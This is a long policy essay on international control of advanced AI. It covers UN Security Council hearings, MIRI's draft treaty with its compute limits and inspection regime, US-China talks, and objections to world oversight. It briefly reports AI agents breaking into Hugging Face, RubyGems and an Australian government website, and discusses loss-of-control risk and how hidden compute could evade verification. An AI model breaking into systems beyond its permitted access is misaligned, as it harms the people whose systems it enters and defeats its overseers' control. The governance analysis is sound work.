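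Incident notices would help with both dangers, and the events of 2026 show why people want them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed its agents were involved in an incident at RubyGems, a software repository, in May, two months before they broke into Hugging Face. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June, which Australia's prime minister disclosed in September. If OpenAI understood in May what had happened, a prompt notice could have alerted other companies. If it did not, a duty to report would not have helped without better monitoring first.

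Bengio's demand for proof before training addresses the central problem, because loss of control could begin inside a developer's own data centre. It is also the request the Security Council is least able to grant, because only national governments can currently refuse a licence and enforce the refusal. Glenn's suggestion that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, draft a model licensing law is probably more practical.

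Some suspicion of the companies' requests is reasonable. A rich company may find strict common tests easier to pass than its smaller competitors do. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face distributes open models, asked the Council for more openness instead. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect a marketing stunt, and answered that independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour. I find that persuasive about the danger, but it isn't evidence that the companies have proposed the right rules.

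### Enforcement without the Security Council

The main objection to this view is that the United States and China could veto enforcement against their own companies. Suppose that the United States has joined an AGI agency and that inspectors find an American company training a model above the agreed limit. The agency asks the company to stop, and the company refuses. Under its statute, the IAEA reports a state that breaks its inspection agreement to the Security Council. If the AGI agency did the same, the United States could veto any action against the company.

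Those who favour the UN reply that most international rules never come before the Security Council. For example, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets minimum standards for aircraft and pilots and audits how well governments apply them. It cannot ground planes, so it relies largely on giving information to other governments, which apply the pressure. They need not recognize foreign certificates that fall below the standards, and the United States and the European Union restrict airlines from countries whose supervision they distrust. Airlines therefore want their home regulators to do well in the audits.

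For AI, published test results could work similarly. A court could use them to decide whether a developer had been careless, an insurer could raise the developer's premiums, and a parliament could ask why its own regulator had approved a model that failed abroad. Norms may also influence the companies directly. Altman told the Council that AI companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again, according to Zee News, and Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required. Each company now decides for itself when it has slowed down enough, and a common test would give outsiders a way to hold the companies to their word.

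The comparison with aviation has an important limit, because an international airline has to land abroad to do business. An AI developer can train a model, use it for its own research and sell it to its own government without foreign permission. Foreign pressure therefore works better on products for export than on secret or internal work.

Great-power governments also disagree about how far the UN should go. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that France asked the Council to support common rules made within the UN, while Russia said that each state should decide on its own controls. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council to concentrate on "sharing best practices", according to The Indian Express. So the United States will accept discussion at the UN but rejects the next step, international rules. Other countries could write an AGI convention without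 it, and might learn a good deal from one another's reports, but the convention would not cover the most advanced training runs.

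## The view that the United States and China must agree first

Some people who want international limits on AI think the United States and China must agree first, because a UN convention could do little without them. They accept the realist point about vital interests but think both governments could come to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. The two governments would limit their own developers, check each other's compliance and then bring in all other countries.

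The fullest plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty and a commentary on its articles. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

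### Why start with two countries

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses from 2025, but the argument depends on the difference between them, because an agreement between the two governments could give them enough time to persuade the others.

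Two governments can also reach a deal more easily than 193. Suppose each government has a 99% chance of accepting a given text, whatever the others do. Two governments would both accept it 98% of the time, but all 193 UN members would do so only 14% of the time. The example exaggerates the difficulty because treaties can survive without every member, but each government whose consent is essential can still hold out for a concession.

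Negotiating in a pair has drawbacks too. Keohane and Martin pointed out that relative gains matter more between two states than in a larger group. A change of leader in either capital could also end the agreement.

Supporters expect wider institutions to follow a deal between the United States and China, as they followed US-Soviet agreement on nuclear weapons. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to other governments, and the treaty now has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them too. Scher and colleagues think the world could not survive even one such holdout building superintelligence, so their draft puts much more pressure on states that stay out than the Non-Proliferation Treaty does.

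### The limits in the draft agreement

Article I forbids every party to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a model will have that ability. The working limits therefore apply to compute, which inspectors can measure:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
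| New model, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only approved methods |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is below the amount of compute developers have already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Companies could keep running those models but could not improve them much. Frontier development would therefore stop as soon as the limit took effect, whereas a limit above the current frontier would let the race continue for a while.

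Article V would require any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips, and those with small clusters could use them remotely. On fairly optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a few undeclared chips could therefore train a small model but would need years to break the main limit.

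Article VIII restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train a large model across many small sites. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other narrow uses would remain legal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think the compute limits would fail without it.

### The council and its two vetoes

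An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would appoint the head of a technical body, set policy and approve the budget. All its proactive decisions would need consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

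The same rule applies to challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Once the Council agreed to a visit, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But if China suspected an American data centre of hiding a banned training run, the United States could refuse its consent. The Council also decides whether a party has broken the agreement, so a finding against the United States would in effect need its own vote.

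The Security Council has the same problem, with five vetoes instead of two. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections, partly avoids this problem because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it. A two-member council could similarly let each government order a fixed number of visits to the other's sites.

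Each government could still retaliate if it suspected the other of cheating. Both would run their own intelligence operations and receive everything the technical body learned. China, for example, could treat an American refusal as evidence of cheating and resume its own training. The agreement would therefore depend on the threat of retaliation, as in the repeated game between two states, and that threat would be a weaker deterrent if cheating produced a decisive lead.

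### What would happen to states that stayed out

Under the draft, outsiders would face harsher terms than the two leading members. Parties would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or chipmaking machines. Outsiders could still rent chips in monitored data centres, though Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties could withdraw this access too. A state that joined could buy chips and use AI under supervision, which gives governments a reason to sign.

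If an outsider tried to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), the parties would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede ASI development". Article XII allows "drastic actions". The agreement could therefore compel a weak state, but the United States and China would face little more than each other's retaliation.

Taiwan needs a special arrangement, because the chipmaker TSMC is based there and China claims the island as its territory. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

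### How each side could check the other

Neither government would take the other's word for any of this. Inspectors and intelligence agencies could use several methods, each with a different weakness:

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from the factory onwards | Where new chips go | Older chips, smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Inspecting data centres | How many chips a declared site has and how it uses them | Sites that nobody declared |
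| Monitoring power use and heat | Large sites, and whether they are busy | Small sites, and the purpose of the work |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Projects with few staff, or with staff who are loyal or afraid |
| Gathering intelligence | Undeclared sites and false declarations | Well-hidden projects |

Counting new chips is the most promising method because so few companies make them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two or three companies make most of the specialized memory. But China is building its own supply chain, and a count of new chips would not include the millions already sold. The draft would require governments to trace those through sales records, compulsory reporting and police work.

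Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a hidden data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and below 100 the search may become quite difficult. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden chips could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days.

One such training run would be smaller than DeepSeek-V3's, so it would hardly give a country a decisive advantage. A run a hundred times larger would take the same 1,000 chips more than three years. Anyone cheating would have to choose between a site big enough to be worth the risk and one small enough to hide. This is the best argument for verification by compute, but it holds only while dangerous models need a lot of compute.

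Inside a declared site, inspectors would need to tell training from inference, which means running a finished model. Training requires the chips to exchange far more data, so inspectors could insist on slow connections between groups of chips, which would allow inference but make large training runs impractical. They could also rerun samples of the declared work to check that the results match. Controls built into the chips might eventually replace some visits, but Scher and colleagues expect good ones to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

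Inference may become a danger too, because a capable model can help design its successor. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously good enough for this to matter much, but that was more than a year ago, and developers have since released much stronger models. If inference can substantially speed up AI research, inspectors have to check what each model is working on, which is much harder.

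Banned research leaves the fewest traces. About 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, so governments could interview many of them and notice if a group of well-known scientists disappeared into a military laboratory. A few people with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to find. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but an engineer on a secret state project would first have to get a message or their family out of the country.

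### Why a fixed limit wears out

A compute threshold is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability has historically fallen about threefold a year, which amounts to 27-fold over three years. If it fell sixfold a year, the three-year drop would be 216-fold.

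The table tracks the compute needed to match a model that requires exactly 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement begins. It also shows how long matching it would take on 16 H100s, the largest group that anyone could own without declaring it.

| Years later | Compute at 3× a year | Time on 16 chips | Compute at 6× a year | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
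| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 2.8 × 10²² | 20 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

The model drops below the 10²² threshold in about two and a half years at the faster rate and in a little over four years at the slower rate. Anyone could then train it without approval.

Governments could lower the limits to keep up with more efficient models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel meet regularly and lower the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. It notes that the European Commission can already revise the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of the European Parliament.

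One problem with this answer is that the limit on undeclared chips would also have to fall. If it fell by a factor of three each year, a limit of 16 chips would become about five after one year and less than one after three, and inspectors would end up monitoring individual computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

The other problem is that a government with a veto could gain more freedom for its developers just by refusing to lower the compute limit. In most institutions a veto preserves the existing rule, but a fixed compute limit gets weaker every year.

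The ban on research is meant to slow this erosion. Even partial success would help. If the yearly improvement fell from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 3.4-fold in three years instead of 27-fold. But progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed 7.2-fold on its own. A secret discovery of that size would undermine the limits before anyone knew to change them.

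### Inspectors who see too much

Better inspections would ease these problems but could make the agreement harder to sign. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an inspected state must reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but the same information may help its rival attack it. If every inspection thorough enough to be convincing is also too dangerous to allow, the two states will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

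The draft agreement has the same difficulty. Each country would provide a register of the location, type and number of chips in every large cluster, updated every 90 days. The register would help inspectors find missing chips, but an attacker could also use it to choose targets. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating chips, because they are then easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement, but a defence ministry that feared a surprise attack would be less willing to sign for the same reason.

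Commercial and scientific secrets would also be at risk. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data, and the technical body could ask for the finished model. Inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember what they had read, which might include methods worth copying. Missile inspections carry less of this risk because inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them.

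Military data centres are the hardest case. The draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreigners at sensitive sites. No army is likely to accept anything stricter, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it at one of these sites.

Older agreements dealt with the trade-off by limiting what inspectors could see. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors outside a missile factory could weigh large vehicles as they left, and sometimes X-ray them, but could not go in. Inspectors outside a data centre could similarly measure its electricity, heat and network traffic. These measurements would show whether the site was busy, but might not distinguish serving millions of users from training a banned model. Checking the connections between chips looks more promising, because an inspector can do it without reading any code. Scher and colleagues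 think research on such methods is at an early stage.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The actual talks between the United States and China have been far more modest. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, a quick call through this channel might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack by the US government. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

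Other details come from only one government. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a fact sheet in which the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and said that both countries had agreed to use that term. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments had evidently not agreed on a name for the talks or a definition of the systems they would discuss.

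The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a useful start on common tests, but his speech does not commit China to anything.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The evidence for this promise is his television interview. The promise is also vague, because an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds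 is involved in the decision.

The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's but much less specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control at all times. A firmer but narrower precedent dates from November 2024, when both governments reported that Xi and President Biden had agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. The leaders' joint declaration with Russia in Shenzhen dealt mainly with matters other than AI, including nuclear risks, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026).

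Trump went further than Bessent in describing what might come next. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He also said he would reject rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value", and that "whoever wins SI wins". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

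Neither government has announced any of the following:

- a limit on the compute or abilities of new models;
- advance notice of large training runs;
- inspections of companies or data centres;
- a definition of an AI incident, with a duty to report one;
- a penalty for breaking a promise.

So far the two governments have reached only the first degree of constraint, which is discussion. If both confirmed the military promise, it would be a rule about how armed forces use AI, and developers would still be free to build it. Bessent made the same distinction when he said that the promise had nothing to do with competition and that the United States must stay ahead. The two sides may have been able to agree on military decisions because doing so put neither at a disadvantage in the race.

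Supporters of a two-power deal can still fit these events into their plan. Scher and colleagues propose building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency, and an incident channel is a reasonable first stage. A step that required each side to give something up, such as notifying the other of each large training run, would be stronger evidence of progress. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but their agenda so far is mainly about tariffs.

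### Two governments deciding for everyone

Even a successful agreement would leave the other 191 UN members subject to limits written by two rivals, the United States and China. The Executive Council could invite some of them to its discussions, but they would have no vote unless it admitted them. The two countries could create exemptions that suited their own companies, limit world production of AI chips and decide which countries could buy the machines to make them.

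The limits would also favour whoever was ahead when they began. American and Chinese companies could keep running models they had already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Mistral could keep its existing models too, but a country without a frontier developer could not train such a model while the ban lasted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divided states by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967.

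The reply is that other countries already live with the consequences of American and Chinese decisions without a vote on them. A halt would fall hardest on the two countries that imposed it and would protect everyone from a danger that most governments could do nothing about. Scher and colleagues also leave room for more members on the Council. They kept it small so it could act quickly, and because neither great power is likely to join a body that could outvote it.

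This reply persuasively defends what the two governments would do to their own companies, since the United States does not need Brazil's permission to stop an American training run. It is a much weaker defence of the governments' powers over outsiders, especially the power to disrupt outsiders' projects. One compromise would let the two governments limit themselves immediately but require the consent of a larger group before anyone used force against a state that had never signed.

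The United States and China would still need help from other governments, since the Netherlands could undermine the controls by letting ASML sell to outsiders. Neither country is waiting for a joint agreement before seeking partners. In July China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South and without the United States, according to Asia Times (2026). The United States is hosting the G20 this year, to which both countries belong, but it has cut back the agenda, and American planners saw the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026).

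## The view that international bodies should not constrain AI developers

The Trump administration, which opposes international control of AI on principle, would have to sign any deal between Washington and Beijing. Its view is separate from the realist belief that the UN cannot restrain a great power's developers. A realist might still wish that a world regulator were possible, and someone who opposes international control might fear that one would work. A legal way around the veto would therefore address the realist's objection but alarm those who oppose international control.

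### The American case

At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). According to the UN's automatic transcript, he also listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he said endanger progress (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). A month later the United States told a General Assembly committee that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive".

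Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest version of this view in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, a speech in New Delhi. He said that AI governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. He described international efforts as either "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

Trump was blunter when he denounced the "globalist scheme" at the General Assembly in September 2026. RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." In the same passage, he said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely and law enforcement could rein things in if necessary.

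The Trump administration does not object to government control of AI companies. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump had claimed "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them earlier that month. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model.

Trump does not reject every international check either. In his 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly, he proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and said he hoped the UN could "play a constructive role", according to the dwkcommentaries blog post *President Trump Addresses the United Nations*.

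### Who would answer to whom

American voters can remove a president who lets a company take reckless risks or stifles a useful industry, but they cannot remove the delegates of 192 other countries, many of which don't hold free elections. Trump came close to making this argument in 2026, when he accused the UN Human Rights Council of criticizing American immigration enforcement while overlooking abuses by repressive regimes (Qazinform, *Trump threatens Iran, pushes 'Super Intelligence' and challenges UN in sweeping address*, 2026).

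The complaint would apply to a body that could bind the United States by majority vote, but no such body exists for AI. The United States can veto the Security Council's orders and stay out of any treaty. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said in 2025 that regulation "stays where regulation can be done in sovereign jurisdictions", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. Russia's delegate raised the opposite worry, telling the Security Council that Western states were over-represented there and might use it to protect their technological lead.

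If people should have some control over power that others exercise over them, people outside the United States should also have some say over American developers. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, Australians bore the risk, but they don't elect the officials who oversee OpenAI. Bengio told the Security Council in 2026 that the threat "does not respect the borders we defend", according to Arab News.

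An opponent could reply that governments often affect foreigners without giving them a vote. The Federal Reserve, for instance, sets American interest rates, which affect borrowers in Brazil. Foreigners who suffer damage can ask for compensation. That might be enough after a website is hacked, but it would be useless after an irreversible loss of control over AI.

Kratsios's preference for local rules has a similar limit. He wants regulation by sector and use, such as separate rules for AI in hospitals and banks. This makes sense for finished products, because a hospital in Delhi may need different rules from one in Denver. But a model that escapes during testing has not yet reached any sector, and it could harm people in any country.

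The democratic argument therefore counts against letting other countries outvote a state that has not consented. It is much weaker against a treaty that an elected government signs and can later leave.

### Bound while others cheat

Suppose the United States and China both promise to limit training runs. The United States has journalists, independent courts and employees who can resign and talk, so a secret breach by an American developer would be fairly likely to come out. A breach in a closed state might stay hidden for years. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

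This is a strong argument against relying on promises and for inspections, which should reveal more new information about a closed society than about an open one. Trump applied the same reasoning to the Biological Weapons Convention when he responded to the danger of cheating by proposing a better way to detect it. Inspectors would still miss some small or well-hidden projects, so the objection remains strong wherever a small breach could be decisive.

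People who fear that others will cheat can still support some international rules. The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, warned the Security Council in 2025 that "malign actors are racing ahead". He wanted democracies to invest in AI for defence, but he also wanted the Council to help govern the technology.

### What a delay would cost

In New Delhi, Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he described as the foundation for a future of abundance that people had "abandoned and left unrealized". If AI can speed up the search for new medicines, a rule that holds it back will lead to the deaths of patients who would otherwise have survived, although nobody will be able to name them.

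Whether delaying advanced AI would save lives overall depends heavily on the size of the danger. As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year, and a treaty delays it by one year. A million people would die who could have been saved. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion, so the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it cut the probability of that catastrophe by one in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. If AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the delay would have to cut the probability by 0.75 percentage points.

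These numbers are small, but a treaty might not reach them. It might delay the careful developers while a careless one carried on, which would lead to deaths and increase the danger. The calculation also gives no reason for delay to someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. Trump has called the existential threat a "hoax", according to Roytburg. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reported that he compared people who warn about AI with those who predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. But a failed climate forecast is not evidence about AI, and some of the warnings come from executives whose companies make money by selling it.

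The harm caused by delay is an argument against strict regulation at any level, including national rules. A single international test could even cost a developer less than a different test in every country. Kratsios himself says that companies need regulatory certainty and that adoption depends on public trust.

His nuclear example also gives some support to the other side. Accidents did much to turn voters against nuclear power, including in countries where they hadn't happened. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union, and Germany hastened its exit after the Fukushima accident in Japan. An AI industry that wanted to avoid similar damage would have an interest in the safety of its foreign competitors.

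### A world authority as a danger in itself

The most serious objection is that an authority strong enough to control AI could become a tyranny. Kratsios told the Security Council that over-regulation encourages centralization and "increases the danger that these tools will be used for tyranny and conquest". He did not explain how, but one can fill in the steps.

An international body that enforced a limit everywhere would need to know where the world's advanced chips were and have the right to enter any data centre and order its owner to stop work. If AGI brought a decisive advantage, whoever controlled that body could decide who got it, so governments and companies would compete for control. People under a bad government can sometimes get help or refuge from another country, but a world authority with a monopoly on AGI would have no outside rival. It might also keep powers that governments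 had granted only for an emergency.

Supporters of international rules reply that AI is already concentrating power. In September 2026, Guterres described an extraordinary transfer of power from governments to a handful of companies and individuals (Kelemen, 2026, *Trump lays out his agenda as middle powers call for more cooperation*). A year earlier, Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Security Council that a global framework was necessary because a few countries and companies were "wielding such immense power over the rest of the world". Bengio put concentration of power first among the three risks he described at the same meeting. Both sides fear domination but disagree about whether an international body would prevent it or make it worse.

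How dangerous an international body would be depends largely on what it could do. An inspectorate that owned no advanced models could abuse its position by blocking a project unfairly or leaking secrets, but it could not use AGI to dominate anyone. A single international laboratory that built AGI on everyone's behalf would have that ability. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for decades without dominating anyone, but this is only modest reassurance because the agency cannot order a reactor to close.

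Governments could reduce the danger further by separating inspectors from the people who act on their findings, letting courts review decisions, and making emergency powers lapse unless members renew them. Emergency limits lapse under MIRI's draft treaty, but the powers it grants against non-members should alarm anyone who worries about concentrated power.

Leaving control to the US government would not remove the problem either. A president with unchecked authority over the leading developers could use their systems against opponents at home or abroad. Congress, the courts and elections give Americans some protection from this, but people in other countries would have much less.

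### Open models as a counterweight

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, shares the fear of concentrated power but has a different remedy. He told the Security Council in September 2026 that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", according to dpa-AFX (2026). He worried that attackers could be better equipped than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries would have much stronger AI than anyone else.

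Open models can narrow these gaps. A hospital or small country can download one and adapt it without asking the developer, who cannot then cut off access. Delangue added that his company had defended itself with AI when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A licensing system that banned the release of capable open models would take such tools away from defenders too. Delangue also has a commercial reason to oppose such a system.

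Releasing models openly helps defenders more in some fields than in others. A software company can use a model to find a flaw and release a fix within hours. A health ministry facing a new virus would need months to make and distribute a vaccine, even if it had the same model as the attacker. Downloading a model also does not supply the chips to run it, so a company with a thousand times more computing power than other users could still get far more out of the same model.

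Delangue's argument therefore counts against strict licences for all models, but counts less against limits on the few that could help someone start an epidemic. He asked the Council for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, so he does not oppose every common rule. The computer scientist Yejin Choi told the Council in 2025 that researchers could also spread access by designing smaller models that learn from less data. A cap on the largest training runs would still allow that work, though MIRI's proposed ban on research into more efficient training might not.

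### Rules that lock in the leaders

Many developing countries fear that rich countries will win the AI race and then make the rules too strict for anyone else to catch up. Kratsios appeals to this fear when he says that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents" and isolates developing countries. A large company can spread the cost of a safety test over millions of customers, but the same test could bankrupt a new firm in Nairobi.

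These countries are far behind in AI. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council in 2025 that Africa had 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. He said Africa refused to be a "lab rat" for new technologies, especially military ones. Pakistan's defence minister warned against a technological monopoly.

These governments complained about who writes the rules and who gets the technology, but they still wanted the UN involved. Pakistan wanted AI governance to rest on the UN's legitimacy, and Sierra Leone asked the UN to lead in correcting the imbalance.

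Kratsios offers other countries American technology instead. Washington would help developing countries pay for it, and a new branch of the Peace Corps would send volunteers to help them use it. He says buyers would own their systems and keep control of their data. However, CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* points out that an American executive order on AI exports is also meant to promote worldwide adoption of US standards and governance models. A country that avoids UN rules could therefore still end up with foreign rules it had no part in writing.

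A limit on the largest training runs would at first restrict American and Chinese companies and hardly anyone in Africa, but it would still preserve the current ranking of countries in AI. Governments could reduce this disadvantage by guaranteeing every party access to the leaders' existing models for medicine and science. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promises help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons. Many of those countries complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain, so they would probably want a written guarantee of access to AI models before they accepted the limit.

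### Which limits the objections rule out

The objections apply very differently to three possible designs:

| Objection | World agency that licenses models by majority vote | Treaty cap on the largest training runs, with inspections | Treaty duty to report serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian states would vote | Strong | Weak, if each party consents and can leave | Weak |
| Others would cheat | Strong, if it cannot inspect | Depends on what inspectors can find | Moderate, though honest states lose little |
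| Benefits would come later | Strong, if licensing is slow | Strong, if the danger is small | Very weak |
| The body would gain too much power | Strong | Moderate | Very weak |
| Open models would suffer | Strong, if every model needs a licence | Moderate, because it affects only the largest | Very weak |
| Present leaders would stay ahead | Depends on who controls the votes | Strong, without guaranteed access | Weak |

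Two beliefs would rule out even the duty to report incidents. One is that AI poses no serious danger across borders, which is hard to maintain after the break-ins of 2026. The other is that a state should never accept international duties concerning its own companies. That principle would also rule out many ordinary aviation and trade treaties that the United States has signed.

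## Whether the law offers a way round the veto

No vote can override a permanent member's veto, but the UN Charter exempts some decisions from the veto, and courts don't need the Security Council's permission to hear a case. Governments have used both routes against permanent members, with mixed results.

### Council votes that a veto cannot stop

Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes under Chapter VI, which lets the Council investigate disputes and recommend how to settle them. If Australia and the United States were in dispute over an American AI company, the United States would in principle have to abstain on a resolution to investigate.

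Britain followed the abstention rule in 1947, after mines off Albania had killed 44 British sailors. It did not vote when the Council recommended that the two countries go to court, but it wanted that result anyway. Permanent members have since often voted on their own disputes, and other governments have seldom objected. When Russia vetoed a draft deploring its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Norway said that Russia should have abstained, but the veto stood.

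Even if every government respected the rule, any of the other four permanent members could still veto the investigation, and the home state could veto a Chapter VII order to halt a training run.

Procedural votes, which cannot be vetoed, are more useful. In January 2022 Russia and China voted against holding a public meeting on the Russian troops near Ukraine, and lost by 10 votes to 2. The Council went further in 1959, when it set up a subcommittee to gather information about fighting in Laos. The Soviet Union voted against this, but the Council's president ruled that the decision was procedural.

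Council members could try the same after an AI incident. But in a 1945 statement, the great powers claimed a veto over whether a question is procedural, which diplomats call the double veto. A subcommittee would also need the host government's consent to enter a data centre.

### Taking a blocked question to the General Assembly

In 1950 the General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution because the United States and its allies wanted a way to act when the Soviet Union blocked the Security Council. The resolution applies when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures, including force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any nine Council members, or a majority of UN members, can call an emergency session, which must meet within 24 hours.

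The first such session dealt with the actions of two permanent members. In October 1956 Israel invaded Egypt, and Britain and France vetoed calls for an Israeli withdrawal before attacking Egypt themselves. The Council then voted 7 to 2 to send the matter to the Assembly. Britain and France voted against but could not block the move, because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. The Assembly called for a ceasefire and created the first armed UN peacekeeping force. British and French troops left before the end of the year.

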